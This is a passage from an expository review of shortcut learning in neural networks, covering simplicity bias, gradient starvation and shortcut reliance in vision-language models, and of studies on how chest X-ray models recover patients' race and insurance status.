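Training favoured colour on those digits because colour predicted the label correctly more often than shape did. In many tasks, the low-level feature has no such advantage. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses perception tasks, in which the intended feature fully determines the label, as when a model has to name the hair colour in a photograph. A predictor that used only the hair would be perfect, so a cue such as the person's sex could not improve it. Ordinary training still produces models that rely on the cue.

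One reason models learn the low-level feature may be that it allows a simpler rule. Standard training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for all bears except polar bears, while shape works for polar bears too but needs a more complicated rule.

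Shah and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by counting the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if all positive cases lie to the right of all negative ones, while four are needed if the two classes alternate in five bands.

In one study, researchers built a dataset with 50 features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy. One feature separated the classes with a single cut, while the other 49 arranged them in five bands. After training networks on this data, the researchers shuffled feature values among the examples to break their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all the others had no effect. The result was the same with 249 banded features and one simple one.

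A repeat of the test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or truck at the bottom. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In a further experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of the other features, now in seven bands, could predict all of them. Without the simple feature, the networks learned the bands and scored 100% on new data. With it, they scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling it reduced their scores to about 50%. The researchers tried many learning rates and other training settings, but this did not help. Adding the simple feature had made the networks less accurate even on data from the same source, which never happens to the ideal predictor in the 85%/95% example.

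These datasets are artificial, and later work has tried to strengthen the case for simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs in them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) extends the concern to data with no obvious shortcut. Even when every group has the same number of examples, a model may do worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it to learn.

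### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias, the tendency of models to rely on the simpler feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and Pezeshki and colleagues later developed a formal theory of the mechanism.

In each small step of training, every example pushes the weights in the direction that would lower its own loss. This push is the example's *gradient*. With log-loss, its strength is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the *margin* m is the model's score, counted as positive if it favours the correct label and negative if it doesn't.

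1. At the start m is about 0, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.5 on all the features it contains.
2. The weight on the cue grows fastest, because the cue is easy to learn.
3. The margin rises in every example where the cue is right. At m = 5 the push has fallen to 0.007, about 75 times weaker than at the start.
4. These examples now barely change any weight, including the weights for the core feature. If the cue is right in 950 of 1,000 examples, only the other 50 still push strongly towards something else.

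Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to read the arrows gets every position in the book right, and nothing in the training then pushes it to learn chess.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane that formed two curved classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard ways of preventing overfitting didn't change this. They also proved, for a simplified case with very wide networks and two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

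If the mechanism is right, preventing the margins from growing so large should help. The researchers tested this by penalizing large network outputs while training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 40.4% on the worst-scoring group, the blond men. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. This supports the mechanism, although the researchers had to tune four settings for this task.

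Starvation may slow the learning of the core feature without stopping it. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the cue was the product of four others. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the cue was simpler or agreed with the label more often, though the strength of this correlation had little effect below a threshold, above which the delay grew sharply. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay left them performing worse.

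Puli and colleagues attribute this preference to log-loss rewarding large margins. Even after a model gets every training example right, the loss can fall further, so training continues to change the weights. In linear models the weights approach the direction of the *max-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution favours a cue with large values, because the cue needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. In their experiment the core feature was always right and had size 1, while the cue was right 90% of the time and had size 10. A weight of 0.1 on the cue therefore produced as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature.

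Each input also contained 298 random numbers. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly by using the cue for most and fitting the random numbers in the rest. When the researchers reversed the cue so that it was right only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%. The model had 300 parameters, so a model does not need more parameters than training examples to fail this way.

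Margins are not the whole explanation, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight for cluster k is

w = πd / (v + πd²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With d = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster containing 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one containing 10% gets 0.17. If the clusters had no internal variation, both weights would be 1. The common pattern also dominates early in training, since the network learns it more than twice as fast in this example (the rates are 1.4 and 0.6). Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance can persist even when training controls the margins.

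### Predictivity and availability

A cue may be easy to learn because it is simple, large or common. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups such advantages under the term *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. It distinguishes this from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. Hermann and colleagues note that the "strength" of a feature in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory mixes the two.

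To vary a feature's accuracy and availability separately, the researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often than that. They placed both in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. In other tests, they made the core feature less available by passing it through extra layers of a random network. They then compared how much each trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier for the same data relied on it. The difference is the model's *shortcut bias*, so relying on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does is not counted as bias.

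When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough advantage in availability, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its availability factor was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models, and Hermann and colleagues proved that a simplified linear network has none.

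Their theory predicts that a nonlinear (ReLU) network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The theory predicts only the direction of the bias, and its proof relies on approximations, including the assumption that there is very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption and found a preference for shortcuts in linear networks too, as Puli and colleagues had in their experiment.

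Size is one thing that makes a feature more available in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained ResNet-18, the small network from the knee X-ray study. It relied more on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. It classified birds on mismatched backgrounds better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background or its colour.

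This may help explain why acquisition parameters are such common shortcuts in medical images. A change in exposure affects every pixel of an X-ray, while an early tumour may occupy only a few.

### Core features that a model learns but underweights

A model that relies on a cue may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them with both normal and plain grey backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the group where each network did worst.

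| Training birds on a matching background | Normal test backgrounds | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks in the lower rows encoded the core feature, the bird, almost as well as the network in the top row, but they relied on it too little, so the background outweighed it in their predictions.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned much about birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without pretraining, using images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half showed a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the cue matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the groups where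 the halves disagreed. A probe on the network's last internal layer could still recover the harder digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but was less accurate for the vehicles. When the cue matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the probe recovered all three.

This qualifies the earlier finding. Shah and colleagues had tested their composite images only with a perfect cue and had examined only the networks' outputs. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons learned the cue and the core feature, and that the cue's neurons remained after the core feature had emerged, which may explain why both features survive. Retraining the last layer can serve as a remedy because reducing its weights on the cue's neurons is enough to change the predictions.

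How often this holds is less clear. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary training learns core features about as well as a method designed to improve results for the worst-performing group, but that pretraining makes a large difference. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a guarantee only for core features that are less noisy than the cue, which would exclude the 85%/95% example. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a fairly simple theoretical case in which ordinary training fails to learn the core feature at all.

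### Larger and newer models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than a bird classifier. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models still take shortcuts. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For instance, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is visible.

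To check each suspected cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept the pattern if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. The remaining 124 patterns form the SpuriVerse benchmark.

None of the 15 models tested did better than chance (40.7%) on the original images. The best score was 37.9%, while the same models scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of this drop comes from how the images were selected, since GPT-4o had got every original image wrong. The generated images give a fairer comparison for models that had no part in choosing the patterns. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on the images with cues and 85.5% on ordinary questions, and o4-mini scored 51.5% and 82.0%. The ordinary questions may also have been easier in other ways.

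Fine-tuning on generated images with cues made the models much better at patterns they had not seen, but worse at ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions | Qwen-2.5-7B: unseen cues | Qwen-2.5-7B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Images with cues and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

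Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to attend to the whole scene, and that shortcuts had contributed to their ordinary performance. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would help on trick questions and hurt on normal ones.

The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores do not show how the best current models would do. Research from 2026 suggests that increasing size alone does not reliably fix the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with text, the largest with 3.6 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.68). On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead,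 size had almost no relation to accuracy on the worst group (0.05). When only the size of the image network differed, the larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Careful data selection also seemed to help. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), however, found that newer models can be more susceptible to misleading context than older ones and attributed this to larger training sets, although one newer model did best on one of its measures.

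Results for language models are also mixed. Korakakis and colleagues report that on HANS, a test in which shared words make one sentence seem to imply another, GPT-2 improved from 61.2% to 70.8% between its medium and large versions. T5 improved only from 77.8% to 78.9% between its large version and one about four times the size. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on video clips in which the words conflicted with other evidence, and found that size made no consistent difference. The models followed the words in 53–65% of these clips but solved 63–73% of them when the words were removed, so here too a cue overrode information the models could use.

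However, shortcuts do not account for most of what such models can do. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) removed the pictures and sound from multiple-choice questions and found that 14 models still scored 9 to 23 percentage points above chance. With the pictures and sound included, they scored about 45 to 55 points above chance.

Some forms of reasoning before answering help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on the original images from 16.1% to 25.0%, but this didn't help Llama or Qwen. Warning the models about misleading cues worked better and brought all three scores to between 41.9% and 51.6%. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), a language model without access to the image sends short factual questions to a vision model and works out the answer from the replies. This raised SpuriVerse scores by 16.3 percentage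 points with one vision model and 6.8 with another.

Training a model to reason can also teach it shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a reasoning model on questions about what people know and believe, using a dataset that allowed shortcuts. The logical consistency of its written reasoning, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learned to choose tools, such as a search engine, based on superficial cues in the request. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time, and it may grow as agents become better at using a tool. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated the shortcuts without reducing performance. Unlike average error, this reward directly discourages the shortcut,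 but it requires a judge of when a tool is necessary. In this experiment, the judge was another language model, GPT-5 Nano.

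## How race and insurance status can be read from X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. They can also predict, much less accurately, whether the patient has public or private health insurance. Radiologists do no better than chance at recognising race from X-rays, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. These findings show that models can extract this information, but they don't establish whether models rely on it when making other predictions, such as a diagnosis.

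### Race in nine image collections

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict self-reported race, using nine collections of images. The three largest together hold about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

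| Images | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The right-hand column matters most because a purely local accident, like the stamp in the earlier example, can't explain it. A network that had learned only the habits of one Boston hospital would not reach 0.97 at Stanford. But all the collections are American, so the result could also be explained by something that accompanies race in hospitals across the United States, whether in patients' bodies or in the way staff take X-rays.

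An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), did much worse, predicting race with an AUC of only 0.66 in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the low score came from how the study reused a network trained on other collections. The small sample may be a simpler explanation, since only about 9% of the patients were Black and the 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79. The AUC for sex was 0.96 on the same dataset, so race seems to take more examples to learn.

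### The obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues then tested which factors the networks might be using to predict race. In some tests, they tried to predict race from a candidate factor alone. In others, they removed the factor from the images or held it constant.

| Candidate | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Index alone | 0.55 |
| Body-mass index | Images of patients with a similar index | 0.92–0.99 |
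| Breast tissue density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast tissue density | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | at most 0.61 |
| Disease | Only images with no finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Images with the brightest pixels clipped | 0.95–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | All together, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |

A low score from a candidate alone means that it isn't sufficient, at least as the researchers measured it, and a high score after its removal means that the network can do without it. The candidate may still contribute in either case, because cues can overlap, as in the knee X-rays. The abstract nevertheless states that the detection is "not due to proxies", while the discussion section says more cautiously that a combination of these features could be partly responsible.

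Two of the tests are also less decisive than the table suggests. Clipping the brightest pixels may have left some bone visible, as the researchers acknowledge. When they trained a network on data in which the racial groups had equal rates of disease, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could explain some of the drop, but disease may matter more than the diagnostic labels alone suggest.

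Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on the networks' ability to recognise race. A *high-pass filter* removes broad shapes and leaves fine texture. Networks trained on heavily filtered images still recognised race when the study's radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays. A *low-pass filter* does the opposite, and performance held up until the images were badly blurred. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.

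The researchers also divided each image into nine squares. Deleting any one square made little difference, and the model usually did almost as well with one square as with the whole image. This rules out a marker in one corner as the only cue. The cue could still come from either the body or the machine, because differences in fat, muscle, bone, exposure or image processing can all affect every square.

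### Shades of grey without the picture

To test how much of this information survives without the picture itself, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each X-ray to a list of 255 percentages, one for each shade of grey from nearly black to white. They left out pure black, which often comes from rotating the image. The list records how much of each shade an X-ray contains but not where it appears, so it doesn't show the ribs, heart or lungs.

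The study used 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from three American university health centres and MIMIC-CXR. The best models were ensembles of decision trees, and the main result was an AUC of 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else. The separate results for each source change how that figure should be interpreted.

| Source | Black or other | Black or White |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 0.63 | 0.67 |
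| Emory | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Minnesota | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The three centres pooled | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| All four pooled | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Adding MIMIC-CXR raised the first score from 0.66 to 0.77, although the models did worst on MIMIC-CXR alone. Black patients account for about 41% of the Emory images and about 18% of those in MIMIC-CXR. The MIMIC-CXR images were also already in their final format, while the researchers converted the others, which may have made the grey levels differ. Part of the 0.77 therefore probably comes from recognising the source, as in the pneumonia study at three hospital systems. The scores within single sources, from 0.60 to 0.74, are more reliable and still better than chance.

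Burns and colleagues also used images from a single model of X-ray machine, taken within narrow ranges of voltage and exposure. When they further restricted one set to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, a network using only the grey levels still had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69. But individual figures from these tests are unstable, and one was 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

The grey levels still partly reflect the patient's body. On average, Black patients' images had more pixels in a dark range that corresponds to background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. These tissues overlap in an X-ray, so no shade corresponds to a single tissue. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be detecting body build. It's also unclear whether networks given the whole image use the grey levels.

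### How staff take the picture

Acquisition parameters, such as the view, the exposure and the machine, can become tied to race through the choices of hospital staff. Morton (2022), in *Black people historically received higher radiation doses*, reports on a historical article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to that article, guidelines in the first half of the twentieth century routinely recommended higher voltages for Black patients because of false beliefs about their bodies, and the practice was still common in 1968. The collections in these studies are decades newer, so the old guidelines are not a direct explanation, but they show how a social belief can alter the brightness of an image.

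Today's voltage and exposure settings don't seem to be the main cue for race. When Burns and colleagues gave a network full images from a single model of X-ray machine, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.99, whether or not they held the settings fixed. Positioning, field of view and later image processing could still have varied.

Models may also recognize race partly from the view, which is the direction the beam takes through the body. In a *posteroanterior* X-ray the beam passes from back to front, usually with the patient standing, while in an *anteroposterior* one it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to leave the bed. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) as evidence that view is a major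 contributor to the recognition of race.

A short calculation puts a limit on this. If a yes-or-no cue is present in a share p of one group's images and a share q of the other's, its AUC is

0.5 + (p − q)/2.

If 60% of one group's images and 40% of the other's are anteroposterior, the view alone gives an AUC of 0.60. For the view alone to give 0.97, the groups' shares of anteroposterior images would have to differ by 94 percentage points. View can shift a network's score for race, but it can't fully explain AUCs that high.

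A modest difference in views can still have medical consequences. Lotter also found that using a separate decision threshold for each view reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis, where a model calls sick patients healthy. In a made-up example, a model with one threshold for all images detects a disease in 90% of sick patients with an anteroposterior image but only 60% of those with a posteroanterior one. If 80% of sick patients in group A have an anteroposterior image, compared with 40% in group B, the model misses a larger share of sick patients in group B.

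- Missed in group A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%
- Missed in group B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%

The model treats the two groups identically within each view, yet it misses far more disease in group B. If the developers instead set each view's threshold so that the model detects 80% of cases, it misses 20% in both groups. They can do this without knowing anyone's race. However, they have to lower the threshold for posteroanterior images, which produces more false alarms among them.

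X-ray view doesn't account for every difference between racial groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals and found racial differences in the false positive rate in 114 of them when comparing patients within each hospital. The difference remained in 102 models when the comparison was also limited to patients with the same view. This result doesn't contradict Lotter's, because false alarms and missed disease are different errors, but it suggests that something besides view separates the groups' scores.

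### Insurance status in normal X-rays

Insurance status is a useful comparison because it wouldn't be expected to show on a chest X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR images to predict whether patients were on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Predicting from the patient's age alone gave the same AUC, so the network may have recognised little besides age.

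In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent signs of old age or illness from revealing a patient's insurance. They excluded everyone aged 65 or over, since most Americans of that age have Medicare, a public programme. They also excluded images with a recorded abnormality or a medical device. These exclusions left 36,255 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. They then trained three kinds of network to distinguish private insurance from public insurance (Medicaid and Medicare combined).

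| Network | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR, White patients only | CheXpert, White patients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MedMamba | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| SwinV2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance. In MIMIC-CXR, models trained only on White patients did about as well as those trained on everyone, so they were not simply recognising race and guessing insurance from it. The lower scores in CheXpert may be due to its small training set of about 2,500 images.

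Chen and colleagues also predicted insurance from age, race and sex together, without images, and the best of five methods had an AUC of 0.59. The images therefore seem to add information, but how much is less certain. The researchers grouped age into only three bands, the first covering ages 1 to 39. A network can estimate age from an X-ray, possibly more finely than that, so 0.59 may understate how much demographics contribute.

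The information about insurance status was spread across the image, as it was for race. MedMamba scored 0.67 on whole images and at least 0.65 with any one of nine squares blanked out. With only one square visible, it scored between 0.59 (bottom right) and 0.64 (top left).

### Does physiology carry the insurance signal?

Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the signal probably comes from patients' bodies, shaped over years by stress, nutrition and access to care. They reason that differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation, because the networks did best on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single medical centre. They also point to the upper and middle chest, where the single squares were most informative and where bone, soft tissue and blood vessels might differ.

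The single-centre argument is weak. MIMIC-CXR supplied almost six times as many training images as CheXpert, and Chen and colleagues give dataset size as a likely reason for the difference in scores. One hospital can also use different X-ray machines in different departments, as Mount Sinai did, and the MIMIC-CXR patients came from intensive care or the emergency department. If publicly insured patients more often arrive through one department, a model could infer their insurance status from signs of which machine took the image.

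The researchers also pooled both frontal views. By the formula above, view alone would give an AUC of 0.70 only if the share of each view differed by 40 percentage points between the insurance groups, which seems large. Several weak cues together could produce a similar AUC. Suppose demographics give an AUC of 0.59 and three other cues, perhaps view, machine and year, give 0.60 each. If the cues are independent within each insurance group and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, combining them gives an AUC of about 0.69. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the result doesn't require a trace of poverty in the body.

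The location of the signal also doesn't show whether it comes from physiology or from how the image was taken. The upper part of a chest X-ray shows bones and blood vessels, but also the position of the shoulders and often a marker for left or right. The most informative square was a corner. Restricting the test to White patients makes it unlikely that the model relies on race, but the signal could still come from physiology or image acquisition.

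A better reason to take physiology seriously is that people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare because of a long-term disability or kidney failure, so the "public" label partly marks illness. A patient whose X-ray has no recorded chest abnormality can still be seriously ill. In that case, some of the signal would come from physical effects of the illness that led to the insurance, rather than from effects of low status on the chest.

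Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positioning, exposure and calibration remain plausible explanations. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 refers to socioeconomic "signals" and no longer describes the networks as possibly "learning socioeconomic segregation itself". A stronger test would compare patients imaged in the same view, on the same machine and in the same department. Another could follow the roughly 8% of MIMIC patients whose insurance changed. If a network's prediction changed as soon as a patient's insurance did, a new clinic or machine would be a more likely cause than a change in the patient's body.

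### Asking a model to describe the difference

Another way to look for the cue is to compare two sets of images and put the differences into words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a system that does this in two stages. First, it gives a language model 20 images from each set, along with computer-written captions, and the model proposes differences. A second model then measures how well each proposed description c fits every image x in the full sets A and B. The description's score is

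s(c) = average fit in A − average fit in B.

The best descriptions go back into the first stage for another round, together with enlarged parts of the images.

Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict race from chest X-rays, using 15,000 images split equally among White, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate. They then compared the images it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. Descriptions that fitted the White set better included implanted ports for giving drugs, breathing tubes at a particular height, and large hernias. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. They conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the recognition of race.

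That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. RadDiff compares the images without altering them, so it can't show which differences the classifier used. The training images weren't matched for age or disease, so one set may have contained sicker people. A hernia is also a physical condition, whatever made it more common in one set. The claim that the classifier underdiagnoses Asian patients has even less support, because this classifier predicts race and makes no diagnoses.

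RadDiff is also likely to miss some kinds of cue. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, its top description earned 47% of the available credit. It also uses the vocabulary of radiology reports, which has no term for a slight shift in grey levels across the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues had already found AUCs above 0.9 for recognising race in images with no finding, so tubes and visible disease can't be necessary for the task. RadDiff's descriptions are best treated as hypotheses for controlled tests, such as comparisons limited to patients without devices.

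### Physical traces of a social category

Studies have firmly established that networks can identify race from chest X-rays at several American hospitals, but not how they do it. Burns and colleagues scored 0.99 using images from one model of X-ray machine with fixed settings, which makes bodily differences a serious candidate explanation, probably a stronger one for race than for insurance status. Shared habits in positioning and imaging patients are also a possible explanation, and none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

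A model trained on X-rays for another purpose can encode a category such as race much more weakly than the images do. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease and then probed it for race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues obtained by training whole networks to recognise race.

An AUC of 0.97 doesn't show that race is a biological kind, a division that exists in nature regardless of how people classify one another, even if the cue turns out to lie entirely in the body. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from how others see people and how they identify themselves. Their networks learned to match images to the race patients had reported. The categories came from hospital records, and the researchers left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them in different ways,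 which left three groups.

A social category can have physical traces without being a biological kind. An X-ray may show that someone spent decades in a coal mine, for example. Where people live, what they eat and what work they do can all affect the body, and in the United States all of these differ by race on average. Ancestry may also contribute, because people classify one another partly by inherited appearance. But Gichoya and colleagues cite research showing more genetic variation within races than between them. Many small average differences can together predict race accurately, even if none of them marks a natural boundary between races.

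## Whether a diagnostic model relies on the category it encodes

A probe that recovers race from a diagnostic model shows that the model encodes race, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. In these models, an *encoder* turns an X-ray into numerical features, and a final layer computes a disease score as a weighted sum of them. A probe uses the same features but learns its own weights. Suppose the features are x and y, the disease score is x + y, and race affects only x − y. A probe can then recover race from x − y, even though race makes no difference to the score.

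Gichoya and colleagues ran a probe of this kind and warned that diagnostic models might be using race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) later probed encoders trained in different ways to check how much such a result means. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from the others in CheXpert.

| Training of the encoder | White | Asian | Black |
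|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosis, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to recognise race as an aid to diagnosis. Yet the probe predicted race as well from this encoder's features as from those of the diagnostic models. Even an encoder with random weights preserved some information about race. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic model relies on race. A failed probe would be more informative, because the model's final layer can only add up weighted features. If a probe of the same kind can't recover race from those features, the layer has little information about race to use.

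### Missed disease and demographic encoding

The first argument for reliance is that models' error rates differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard network on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection, and on all three combined (707,626 images). One of the labels was "no finding". A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, and the researchers call the share of sick patients misclassified this way the underdiagnosis rate. They used the same threshold for all patients and averaged the results of five training runs.

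In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that the rates for four groups defined by race and sex differed by up to 12.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 to 4 points expected by chance. The NIH collection was an exception. Its rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but it contains few patients that old, and its hospital admits people only for research.

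In the groups where the model missed more disease, it also misclassified fewer healthy patients as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that random noise would have raised both kinds of error. They also warn that the labels, which come from doctors' reports, may already omit more disease in some groups than in others.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked these errors to encoding. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They probed the models' features for each attribute and measured the *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

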